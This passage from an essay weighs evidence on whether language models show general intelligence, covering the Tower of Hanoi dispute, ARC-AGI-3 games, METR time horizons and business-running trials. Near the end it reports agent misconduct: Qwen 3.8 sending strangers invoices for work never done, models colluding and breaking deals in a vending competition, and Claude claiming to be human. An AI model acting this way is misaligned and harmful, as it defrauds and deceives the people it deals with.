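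In the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third peg as a spare. Only one disk can move at a time, and a larger disk cannot sit on a smaller one. The solution is recursive. To move n disks, the player moves the top n − 1 to the spare peg, moves the largest disk to the target peg, then moves the n − 1 back on top of it. This takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the length of the solution, from 127 moves for seven disks to 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten.

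Shojaee and colleagues tested each model 25 times on each puzzle size. The models did well on small Tower of Hanoi puzzles, but their accuracy collapsed at around seven or eight disks. Marcus notes in *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?* that Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved fewer than 80% of the seven-disk puzzles and almost none with eight disks. The models also reasoned less as the puzzles approached the point of collapse, although they had plenty of their token budget left. When the researchers put the algorithm in the prompt, so that the model only had to follow it, accuracy still collapsed at about the same point.

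The best-known reply is *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* by Lawsen (2025), who credited the AI model Claude Opus with most of the writing. He made three main objections.

The first concerned output limits. Lawsen estimated that each move takes about ten tokens, so a limit of 64,000 tokens would rule out towers of more than 12 or 13 disks. But eight disks need only about 2,550 tokens, as Marcus also pointed out in *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper*. Lawsen acknowledged that the collapse came well before the limit and suggested that models were choosing to stop early. One had written that it would stop "to avoid making this too long." Shojaee and colleagues replied that the models usually made an illegal or wrong move long before the end, at around move 40 of 255 for eight disks.

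Lawsen's objection to the River Crossing puzzle was stronger. Pairs of actors and agents must cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too. The puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, yet Shojaee and colleagues had scored the models as failing these cases. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) makes the same criticism. Shojaee and colleagues removed the unsolvable cases from a later version, but noted that most of the models were already failing with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves.

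Lawsen also asked models for a short program that solves the 15-disk Tower of Hanoi, instead of a list of its 32,767 moves. They nearly always succeeded, although he ran too few trials for firm statistics. Marcus sees this as vindicating his view that AI needs to combine neural networks with symbolic methods such as code. Shojaee and colleagues compare asking for a program to letting a student use software in a calculus exam. A simpler problem is that programs for the puzzle are all over the web, so a model could produce one from memory.

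In *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*, Marcus called the comment an "error-ridden joke." An early version did contain mathematical errors, which Lawsen corrected, but the comment was right that some of the puzzles were unsolvable.

Neither side's simplest explanation fits the results. If models made errors at a constant rate per move, a model that solved 75% of the 127-move puzzles should solve about 56% of the 255-move ones, which are about twice as long. Claude solved almost none. It also went wrong sooner with 12 disks than with ten, so something other than a constant error rate affected the larger towers. Claude may have memorized the smaller solutions or cut its reasoning short, but the experiment doesn't show which.

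Marcus admits that many people also fail with eight disks, but he answers that they fail because their memory is limited, which doesn't excuse a machine, and that AGI should combine human adaptability with the reliability of computers. That combination is reasonable to want from a technology, but general intelligence doesn't require it, because people wouldn't meet that standard. Iman Mirzadeh gave Marcus a better argument, which doesn't depend on people being perfect. He said that the models' process was not logical, since giving them the algorithm didn't help. Shojaee and colleagues found that the algorithm also didn't help with Checker Jumping, a less familiar puzzle, which counts against the objection that the models gained nothing only because they already knew the famous algorithm.

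### Does a drop in accuracy show recall?

The first premise assumes that the altered task is no harder than the original, which is difficult to ensure. Wu and colleagues note that base-9 sums have more digits on average than base-10 sums. *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026) attributes the difficulty of Apple's puzzles partly to the number of possible moves at each step, so a short puzzle can be harder than a long one.

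The premise also sets a standard that people don't meet. Most adults would be slow at base-9 addition and make mistakes because they know their base-10 sums by heart, but nobody concludes that they can't add. Wu and colleagues accept that people might do worse under time pressure, but hypothesize that they would recover if they had time to reason and revise. If that is right, the informative comparison is between people and models that both have time to check their work, which GPT-4 in 2023 mostly did not have.

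A model can retain considerable ability even when its score drops. Guessing would get about 1% of two-digit base-9 sums right, so 39% is poor but far above chance, and GPT-4's 88% with examples is hard to explain by recall of base-10 sums. The chess score of 54%, however, is about what guessing would achieve. The same test can therefore give evidence that a model relies on recall for one skill and evidence against it for another.

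Recalling the parts of a solution also doesn't mean recalling the whole. People do long multiplication by combining a memorized times table with a procedure. Dziri and colleagues' model seems to have memorized the parts but lacked the procedure. That is a real failure, but the memorized parts alone would not have shown it. The model's wrong working behind right answers is much better evidence that it lacked the procedure.

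### Easy questions in 2026

These experiments tested models from 2023 to 2025. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic*, a 2026 forum post, complains that people still commonly cite the reworded school problems, but its author had seen no follow-up explicitly showing that newer models had overcome the weakness.

*Humanity's First Exam*, which Kelly and colleagues at Google published in November 2026, is the most useful recent test. It has 544 questions that are easy for people but that at least one model had already got wrong. The best five of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and close variants of a question. Kelly and colleagues argue that ordinary benchmarks measure a model's best performance and hide its worst.

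The fall to 86% is much smaller than the drops of 2023, and it may owe little to the variants. A model with a random 3% chance of error would get five tries in a row right about 86% of the time, even if the question never changed. Random errors make a model less reliable, but they are not evidence of memorization. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped far less with these than with text. Misreading a picture is a different failure from repeating a memorized solution.

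The pattern of errors is also evidence against memorization. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) compares people with reasoning models on 160 problems in abductive reasoning, or finding the best explanation for something. People were right 49% of the time on problems that at least three-quarters of the models failed, and 85% of the time on those that at least three-quarters solved. A model that had memorized the problems should have found them all easy, so the results rule out memorized answers to those particular problems, though models could still have absorbed human habits of explanation from their training text.

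### Proofs that nobody had written

The computer-checked proofs of 2026 are the strongest evidence that these strengths do not rest on memorization. When Claude and Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, the training data contained no proof to remember. The same is true of the Navier–Stokes problem. OpenAI reports that an internal model generated a proof and that Astra then formalized and verified it.

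The proofs also count against the claim that models can't manage long chains of steps. According to Mowshowitz's *AI #196*, the Riemann proof is 76,000 lines long even after shortening, and a proof checker accepts a proof only if every step is valid. By comparison, the Tower of Hanoi with eight disks needs 255 moves. The comparison isn't entirely fair to Dziri and colleagues, because a checker reports errors that the model can then fix, which raises c in their formula. But they themselves suggested adding such refinement methods, and people also rely on checking to get through long proofs.

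A system limited to recall couldn't combine known results to reach a new one. A critic can object that the models recombined human work and that Alpoge shares the credit for the Riemann proof, but human mathematicians also build on earlier work and collaborate.

A better reply is that the proofs show what models can do in one field, where a computer can check every attempt and developers can train on the results. The proofs refute the claim that all of the models' strengths are recall, but they don't show that a model's legal advice or chess relies on more than recall. A critic can still test those strengths one at a time.

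### Is reliance on recall a disqualifier?

Of the five candidate deficits, a complete inability to go beyond memorized solutions is perhaps the strongest candidate for a principled disqualifier. General intelligence requires some ability to apply a skill in a new form, and ordinary people have that ability. A system without it would fail at nearly every kind of unfamiliar task. This deficit therefore passes the necessity, human parity and reach tests.

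The claim that language models' strengths rest on memorization fails the test of competence. GPT-4 more than doubled its base-9 score when given worked examples, and recall can't explain the proofs. The weaker claim that models do worse on unfamiliar forms of a task than on familiar ones is true, but it fails the parity test because people do too.

The evidence on repair and stability also favors the defenders. Further training of the usual sort produced reasoning models, which were harder to mislead with irrelevant clauses. Later reasoning models helped prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. Dziri and colleagues failed to repair multiplication by training, but they were using GPT-3. Reliance on recall is therefore a narrow shortfall in current models. It is a reason to discount a high score on a familiar test until the model has also done well on altered versions.

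## Adapting to unfamiliar problems

Adding in base 9 is unfamiliar to most people, but anyone who can add already knows the method. A harder test is a problem for which the solver has no method, such as a game with unknown rules. If language models could only use skills their developers had trained into them, their generality would be limited by what the developers foresaw, however many skills they had. Critics who make this argument often draw on François Chollet, who defined intelligence as the ability to adapt and designed a well-known series of tests to measure it.

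### Intelligence as efficiency in learning

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) uses chess to distinguish skill from intelligence. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have learned it, and someone who can learn chess can learn many other things. A chess program's skill doesn't show that it can learn chess or anything else, because its programmers may have supplied the skill. Chollet concludes that only the skill of acquiring new skills across a broad range of tasks demonstrates intelligence.

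He therefore defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. In simplified form,

intelligence = average over tasks of [value × skill × generalization difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)]

Skill is how well the system ends up doing a task, and value is how much we care about that task. Priors are the share of the solution that the system starts with. Experience is the relevant new information it gets from practice. Generalization difficulty, which runs from 0 to 1, measures how much the simplest program that handles the practice cases would have to change to handle the test cases too. If that program handles the test cases unchanged, the difficulty is 0 and the task adds nothing to the measure.

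Suppose two systems reach the same skill at a new game. One starts with 10% of what it needs and the other with 50%, and each gets another 30% from practice. Chollet's formula divides by the sum of the two, which is 0.4 for the first system and 0.8 for the second, so, other things being equal, the first scores twice as high. Nobody can calculate these quantities exactly, because Chollet defines them by the length of the shortest possible program, which no general procedure can find. The formula is therefore more useful as a guide to designing tests than as a way to calculate exact scores.

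Chollet doesn't present this as the only correct definition of intelligence. A speaker in the dialogue in *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) doubts that our broad everyday notion of intelligence reduces to efficiency in acquiring skills, but finds it hard to deny that such efficiency is a manifestation of intelligence. Critics of language models need only the claim that a general intelligence must be able to learn to do new things, which is much easier to accept than a requirement to have a body or never to make a false statement. Small children can learn to do new things, and so can people who are paralyzed or have never been to school.

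Chollet's definition also doesn't give critics a way to rule a system out, because he says that general intelligence is a spectrum and "not a binary property". A system that learned inefficiently would still have a little of it. Critics therefore have to add a threshold. ARC Prize, a foundation that Chollet started with Mike Knoop to run his tests, sets it at the human level, defining AGI as a system that can acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. But few people would say that anything below that standard has no general intelligence at all.

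### From puzzles to games

Chollet published the first test, now called ARC-AGI-1, in 2019. Each puzzle shows about three pairs of colored grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has a different rule, such as completing a symmetrical pattern or picking out the most common shape. The puzzles require no language or facts about the world, only basic notions such as objects, counting and simple geometry, which children have by about age four.

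Making language models bigger did little to improve their scores on ARC-AGI. Scores rose sharply in late 2024 with OpenAI's o3, which reasoned at length before answering. ARC Prize released a harder set, ARC-AGI-2, in March 2025, and by November 2026 the best models scored above 95% on that as well.

In *ARC Prize 2025*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) suspected that training had partly prepared models for ARC puzzles, whether or not developers intended it. The puzzle files represent colors as numbers. When ARC Prize tested Google's Gemini 3, the model used the right color for each number, although the prompt never mentioned colors or ARC. A developer could also use a model to generate and solve millions of similar puzzles, then train it on the solutions that pass a check. A new puzzle would then require much less adaptation.

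ARC Prize responded with a new kind of test, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a set of 135 small video games released in March. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 colored cells and can press a few keys, click on a cell or undo a move. Nobody tells the player what the keys do or how to win, so the player has to explore, work out how the game behaves, guess the goal and plan a way to reach it. The designers left out words, numbers and recognizable pictures, and tried to make every game different from existing games and from the others in the set. ARC Prize published 25 of the games and kept 110 private, and it uses 55 of the private games to test commercial models. The private games are harder than the public ones and deliberately unlike them.

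To measure human performance, ARC Prize paid 486 members of the public to try 414 candidate games without instructions. Ten people tried each game, and ARC Prize considered a game for the test only if at least two of them completed every level. The human baseline for a level is the median number of actions taken by the people who completed it.

A model's score on a level is

(human baseline ÷ model's number of actions)²

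with a small bonus for beating the baseline. A model that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25% for that level, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels count for more. In a game with six levels, the first carries 1/21 of the weight and the last carries 6/21.

ARC Prize's claim that humans can solve 100% of the games means that some people can solve each game, not that a typical person can solve them all. The baseline also excludes people who gave up. An ordinary person would therefore score below 100%, so a model doesn't need a perfect score to match ordinary human ability.

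### From below 1% to 100% in eight months

The best model at launch, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. A system that cleared only the first level of a six-level game, as efficiently as the human baseline, would score about 5% on that game, so the models available in March were failing at nearly everything.

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examines 160 replays of the two models, which had scored 0.43% and 0.18%. Most often, the models identified what an action did but didn't use that to understand the game as a whole. In one game, Opus 4.7 found within six moves that one key rotated a container and another dipped it in paint, but it never worked out that it should rotate the container and then dip it to copy a target pattern.

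The models also mistook unfamiliar games for familiar ones. GPT-5.5 took a game about combining keys for Breakout, the arcade game with a bat and a ball. We would expect this of a system that relies on recall. Sometimes a model completed a level without understanding it. Opus 4.7 won the first level of another game in 37 actions under the false assumption that a click teleported its character. The second level required pushing objects into place, and the model never recovered from its mistake.

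The table shows how scores then rose on the hidden games that ARC Prize uses for commercial models. The two columns differ in whether the harness keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next. ARC Prize began reporting both scores in September.

| Released (2026) | Model | Standard harness | Harness that keeps hidden reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
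| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The figures come from ARC Prize's *Results* page and from Faisal (2026), *ARC Prize 2026*, which reports the results the foundation announced on December 4. In the same announcement, Tufa Labs won a contest for programs that can run offline, scoring 72.56% on the games, so progress isn't limited to companies with huge data centers. Nobody has yet won the $700,000 grand prize.

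Many smaller language models have not improved in the same way. Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 2.8% in October. Inkling 2 Small, from Thinking Machines, scored 2.6% in November, although it solved 82% of the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. A model can evidently be good at working out the rule behind a puzzle and still score very low in a game it has to explore.

### What Astra did

Astra kept notes on each game in a shorthand it made up as it went along. It recorded where the objects were, which controls moved them, what rules seemed to hold and what remained to be done. One plan read "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", a sequence of changes to moving parts that Astra identified by color number. ARC Prize had seen similar notes from other models, but thought Astra's were unusually precise.

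In another setup, Astra could also write and run programs. For a maze game, it wrote a program to find routes. When guards and patrols appeared, it added programs for fighting and for predicting the patrols' movements, and another that checked its predictions against what happened on the screen. The models in the spring replays mostly did not make this kind of check. They tended to keep a wrong theory after the evidence contradicted it, or never settled on one.

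Astra needed about half as many actions per level as the human baseline on average, and fewer than the baseline on 96% of levels. The baseline counts only people who completed the level, so Astra used fewer actions than the typical successful player. The result surprised ARC Prize, which had expected AI systems to need far more exploration than people even when they eventually won. It found that once a leading model understands a game, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person.

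### What the games leave out

The games are much simpler than most of what people have to adapt to. ARC Prize acknowledges that they are closed and deterministic: the same action in the same situation always has the same effect, and every level has a fixed way to win. Someone starting a new job faces colleagues who change their minds, unwritten rules, and goals that may turn out to be wrong. Although Astra's scores are strong evidence that it can learn unfamiliar rules, they are weak evidence that it can cope when there are no firm rules.

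A high score could also reflect preparation. *ARC-AGI-3* warns that a developer could train a model on many artificially generated games of the same kind, and a score can't show whether this happened. The hidden games are unlike the public ones, which makes such preparation harder but not impossible. Chollet's formula would count such training as priors and give the model less credit.

Cost is another objection. Astra's 99.9% run cost about $19,000 in computing, or roughly $340 per game, while ARC Prize paid people about $13 per game attempted. Chollet left computing out of his 2019 definition, though he allowed that it could be added. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* page, by contrast, treats efficiency as part of "true intelligence" and plots every score against its cost. Cost matters to anyone who wants to use these systems, but it is a poor criterion for general intelligence, because a system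 doesn't become more intelligent when computing gets cheaper.

Joscha Bach objects to the amount of training data language models use. He told Musser that a truly intelligent system would be much more compact than a person and would have read far less. That can't be a requirement for general intelligence, since people don't meet it. A fairer objection would compare the amount of language that models and children learn from. By the arithmetic in *AI Learning Efficiency*, a post on Wellesley College's computer science site, a child who heard 100 words a minute for 12 hours a day would have heard about 105 million words by the age of four. Real children hear far fewer, while language models train on billions of tokens.

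If evolution has already trained the child, it probably did so by passing on a better way of learning rather than a store of knowledge. According to the post, the human genome holds only about 700 megabytes of information, while even a small language model with 8 billion weights takes up about 12 gigabytes.

The comparison leaves out everything a child sees and touches, but children probably do learn much more from each word than language models do in training. It doesn't follow that a trained model learns badly. The training process and the finished model facing a new game are different learners. ARC-AGI-3 tests the finished model and compares it with adults who bring decades of experience. Chollet's formula also counts only priors relevant to the task, so a model trained on much of the internet loses little credit on a game unlike anything there. Anyone who thinks general intelligence belongs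 to the training process will still find that process lacking, but the finished model is what answers our questions.

The last objection is that the games don't test invention. ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, and Faisal reports that it will test for the "invention gap", the ability to create new ideas instead of applying known ones. ARC Prize's team accepts that AI can work through open problems exhaustively once someone has formalized them, and cites the Riemann proof as an example. On this view, people still supply the questions. Ben Goertzel similarly complains that Astra has no creative spark.

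Most people can improvise, for instance by using a shoe as a hammer, and a system that could never invent in this modest way would have a serious deficit. Astra's shorthand and its maze programs look like this kind of invention, since nobody gave it either one. General intelligence can't require ideas that change a science, because very few people ever have one.

### A new requirement or a moved one?

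ARC Prize has released three tests, each of which models have nearly mastered, and is working on a fourth. It was keeping to its stated position when it declined to call Astra an AGI in September, even if the succession of tests can look like moving the goalposts. Before Astra's release, Lukas Donkers, who helped to make the games, told Push to Talk in *To Prove We Haven't Reached AGI* that a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 would not mean AGI had arrived, though an unsolved benchmark would show that it hadn't.

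Chollet had already set this standard in December 2024, writing that we will know AGI is here when it becomes impossible to create tasks that are easy for regular humans but hard for AI. By that measure, every benchmark is an attempt to find such a task, and solving one does not show that AGI is here, because people may still be able to create others.

Chollet's standard is coherent but extremely demanding, because a system must succeed at every task that people find easy. A brilliant visitor from another planet might fail at something any child can do because its senses or instincts differed from ours. By this standard, the visitor would lack AGI-level ability, even if it could learn most things faster than we can. If researchers could no longer find tasks that are easy for people but hard for AI, that would be excellent evidence of general intelligence, but finding one doesn't show that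 a system lacks it.

Replacing puzzles with games was a principled change because developers can train models on puzzles of a known kind, a reason that would have been just as good if models had still been failing. At least some ordinary people pass each part of the new test, and ARC-AGI-4 should meet the same condition. If ordinary people can do its tasks and leading models can't, it will show a real difference between them. If only gifted inventors can do the tasks, it will measure something beyond general intelligence and depart from Chollet's own standard.

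### Applying the six tests

General intelligence plausibly requires some ability to learn new skills without being prepared for them. It doesn't require learning them as efficiently as humans do, for the reason Chen and colleagues gave about the chess master who needed ten years instead of one. Requiring some ability to learn passes the human parity test, since nearly everyone can learn to do something new, but requiring perfect scores on ARC-AGI-3 would fail it, since most people wouldn't get them. An inability to adapt would affect every unfamiliar task, so it would have a wider reach than any other deficit critics have proposed.

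The competence test raises doubts about the low scores of early 2026. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, built a harness that makes a model write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happens in the game, and plan with it. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95% on the public games with this harness and 13% without it, using the same weights. It seems the model had most of the necessary abilities but did not combine them unprompted.

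However, the public games are easier, and people who know them can build help into a harness. *ARC-AGI-3* describes a harness that raised Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97% on one game and left it at 0% on another. The people who designed the harness deserve some of the credit for such scores. This objection applies less to Astra, which scored 62.7% on hidden games with only a minimal harness and its own notes.

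The claim that language models can't adapt has held up poorly on repair and stability. In January 2026, Chollet and colleagues wrote that current AI reasoning was fundamentally limited by what the models knew, whereas human reasoning was not. But the leading models' scores on the games, which require almost no knowledge, rose from under 1% to 100% between March and November. Many smaller models still have the weakness, but it can't be inherent to language models.

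A complete inability to adapt would therefore be a principled disqualifier, but the strongest language models of December 2026 can adapt to some extent. They may still fall short on open-ended problems, which ARC-AGI-3 can't measure. For that shortfall to disqualify them, critics would have to show that models fail at open-ended problems ordinary people can handle, and that new models keep failing at them.

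## Losing coherence over long tasks

An agent that can learn a new game in a few hundred moves may still be unable to do a job that takes thousands of steps. Long jobs require coherence, which means keeping the goal, the facts and past decisions consistent as the work goes on. For example, a shopkeeper might lose track of a past decision and reorder stock that is already on its way, or lose track of the goal and sell at a loss to please customers.

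Coherence differs from the ability to solve hard problems. Someone who thinks consistently can still fail to find a short proof. Sorting ten thousand letters is easy, but the sorter must apply the same rules to the last letter as to the first. Coherence also differs from remembering earlier sessions, since an agent can contradict itself within a single task.

Critics such as Quattrociocchi and colleagues argue that a general intelligence must be able to pursue a goal over a long period, and that language models can't. The requirement is reasonable, since few jobs consist only of tasks that take a few minutes. But it doesn't specify how long the period must be, and much of the dispute depends on that.

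### The compounding argument

Yann LeCun has argued since 2023 that language models go wrong on long outputs because of how they work. A model writes one token at a time, and each token has some chance of taking the answer off course. Suppose that each step, whether a token or an action, succeeds with probability p, and that one failure ruins the whole task. Then

chance of getting through n steps = pⁿ

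Dziri and colleagues derived a limit on how often a model that never recovers from a mistake can complete a long task. If the model has a 99% chance of getting each step right, the limit is about 37% over 100 steps. Higher accuracy per step only delays the decline, and LeCun concluded that nobody could fix the problem without a major redesign.

The formula assumes that all steps are equally risky, that errors are independent, and that the model never repairs an error. The argument depends most on the last assumption. If the model fixes a share r of its errors, the chance that a step leaves a lasting error is q = (1 − p)(1 − r), and the chance of completing n steps without one is (1 − q)ⁿ. The table uses p = 0.99.

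| Share of errors fixed | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | below 0.01% | almost 0% |
| 9 in 10 | 90% | 37% | below 0.01% |
| 99 in 100 | 99% | 90% | 37% |

An agent has an even chance of getting through about 0.69/q steps, where q is the chance per step of an error it doesn't fix. If it makes an error on 1% of steps, that is 69 steps without repair. Fixing nine errors in ten raises it about tenfold, to 693. There is also a limit to how long a task people can reliably complete, so the compounding of errors doesn't show that the limit for language models is lower than ours or that it can't be raised.

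An agent is even more likely to succeed at a long task if it can find and fix old mistakes. A novelist who notices in chapter 20 that a character's eyes have changed color can go back and correct chapter 3. In Dziri and colleagues' formula, which allows for late recovery, the chance of being right levels off as a task gets longer instead of falling to zero.

But an agent can repair only the errors it notices and can undo. A proof checker flags a bad step at once, while a bad business decision may look fine for weeks, and a sent email cannot be taken back. A critic can therefore strengthen LeCun's argument by claiming that language models stay coherent only where they get feedback on their errors.

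### Time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of a task by how long skilled people need to do it. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds at a stated rate. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the current procedure.

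METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do self-contained tasks that a computer can mark. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of the people who succeeded. METR then runs the agent on each task six times and fits a curve that relates success to length. One way to write such a curve is

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a task takes a human, h is the 50% time horizon, and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the predicted success rate is 80%. If h is ten hours and β is 1, the 80% horizon is two and a half hours and the 99% horizon is about six minutes. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would take many more very short tasks, and a few faulty ones could distort the result.

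A time horizon measures the difficulty of a task, though people often misread it as the length of time an agent can work by itself. Agents are usually several times faster than people at the tasks they complete. A thousand one-hour problems also don't make a thousand-hour task, since a thousand people could divide them up. METR's example of a long task is debugging a complex system in which each fix reveals problems that make sense only to someone who knows what they have already tried. Such work takes both coherence and skill, and a time horizon doesn't measure them separately.

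| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | April 2025 | 110 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | about 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | about a work week |

The Astra figure is from METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 20, 2026), which uses a new set of tasks that includes much longer ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) gives the doubling time as roughly 3.6 months, compared with METR's original estimate of seven months for 2019 to 2025. Kwa and colleagues attributed the growth partly to models' greater ability to adapt to mistakes, which LeCun's formula leaves out.

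The individual estimates are imprecise. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, gave a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6's time horizon. She didn't take the central estimate literally, partly because there were too few long tasks with reliable human times. When METR (2026) enlarged the earlier task set in January, it had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours and estimated the rest. METR later called any measurement above 16 hours on that set unreliable.

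Estimates of the horizons also depend on the data and statistical methods used. In March METR (2026) fixed a modeling mistake, which lowered its estimates of recent models' horizons by up to 20%. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error in the human times, as large as the usual difference between one person and another, would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of that analysis. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) adds that equal multiples of the horizon are not equal advances, since going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. We can therefore be confident that horizons have grown a lot, but much less confident about how long they are now.

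Compounding errors also don't seem to explain METR's results. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If random slips had caused the failures, tasks of similar length would have had similar success rates, and an agent with a 50% chance of success on each run would have succeeded on all six runs for only one task in 64. Most of GPT-5's failures probably came from lacking a skill the particular task required, not from losing coherence.

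### A simulated year in the vending business

Vending-Bench, which Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson of the AI testing company Andon Labs introduced in 2025, isolates coherence better. An agent runs a vending machine for months of simulated time, ordering stock, setting prices and paying a $2 daily fee. Each decision is easy, so failures are more likely to come from losing track of the task. Claude 3.5 Sonnet made a profit in most runs, but every model had runs that derailed. Agents misread delivery schedules, forgot orders or got stuck in loops of increasingly strange messages, and they rarely recovered. In one run, Claude treated the fee as a cybercrime and tried to report it to the FBI. The one person who tried the simulation ended with about $840, less than half of Claude's average.

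Backlund and Petersson found no clear link between the derailments and when the context window filled up, so running out of space was probably not the cause. But a long context can make models less reliable before the window is full. Researchers at Chroma, a database company, reported in 2025 that the 18 models they tested performed less reliably as the input grew, even when the task stayed simple.

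An agent can also lose track of what it has done when earlier text drops out of its context window. In April 2026 Andon Labs put an agent called Mona, which ran on Google's Gemini, in charge of a real café in Stockholm. Landymore (2026) reports in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* that Mona set up electricity and internet, advertised for staff and secured a permit for outdoor seating, but also ordered 6,000 napkins, 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of employees, and canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs blamed the context window, because Mona had no record of an order once it had dropped out of the window.

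Models have become better at running the simulated business. In Vending-Bench 2, according to Epoch AI, the agent works through a full year and many millions of tokens while dealing with dishonest suppliers and late deliveries. Andon Labs calculated that a good strategy would make about $63,000. When it introduced Vending-Bench 2, it thought models were staying coherent for longer but still lacked some of the analytical skills needed for a top score. In August 2026 it had three models compete against each other for a simulated year. Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182, as Vending Times reported in *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it, which broke its promise but may have been coherent, since undercutting competitors is one way to make money.

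### Real businesses

In 2025 Anthropic tried the same idea with a real shop in its office. It told Claude to make a profit and warned that Claude would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. Blockworks' *The theory and practice of AI companies* reports that Claude lost money, in part because employees talked it into selling products well below cost, and that it once claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer. These are clear failures of coherence, because Claude lost track of its instructions and of what it was.

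The newest experiment is harder to interpret. On November 30, 2026, Andon Labs had Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon start five businesses each and run them for 77 hours without human help. Each business had $1,000, a bank account, a debit card, web hosting, email and a browser. The rules banned unsolicited sales messages and required easy refunds, delivery within 24 hours, and a product that customers couldn't get just by asking a chatbot (Faisal 2026, *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*). All 15 businesses lost money. The table combines the results for individual businesses from Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*.

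| Model | Sales, all five businesses | Average loss | Smallest and largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $89 | $18, $254 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $203 | $95, $503 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $256 | $130, $311 |

Astra came first because it spent the least, and an agent that spent nothing would have beaten it. Claude made 11 of the 12 sales, so it arguably did best at the work itself. Few people could build a profitable business from nothing in 77 hours without contacting potential customers, so the losses are weak evidence of any deficit and even weaker evidence of incoherence.

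How agents spend their time is more informative. In an earlier trial, Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), each agent got $300, a computer and 72 hours to make as much money as possible. None earned anything. Nearly all of them chose to sleep for most of the time, and one, Muse, slept for more than 40 hours straight. Sleeping that long looks more like giving up on the goal than sensibly waiting for a reply. Qwen 3.8 pursued money consistently, though dishonestly, by sending strangers more than $12,000 in invoices for work it had never done.

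In *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business*, Bottleneck Labs gave GPT-5.6 Sol a working iPhone app to promote for 24 hours. The agent made some legitimate improvements to the code, then spent much of the day repeatedly searching for a way to reach customers. The app gained five users and no revenue. The agent still had its goal but kept retrying an approach that wasn't working, so it was failing to learn from its own record of the day.

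### Freelance projects and research work

The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on long projects that cannot be graded automatically. Mantas Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, using real freelance projects that had taken professionals about 29 hours on average. Judges decide whether the agent's work is at least as good as the professional's. The best agent met this standard on 2.5% of the projects in 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% each for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

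The index doesn't measure coherence separately. In 2025, poor quality was a more common fault than inconsistency, such as a house that looked different from one drawing to the next. But an agent can't match a professional on a project of that size if it loses track of the brief, so the rise from 2.5% to 41.3% is good evidence that agents are staying coherent for longer. It also counts against the claim that models stay coherent only where they get feedback on their errors, because an agent gets no automatic feedback that a client will dislike the design.

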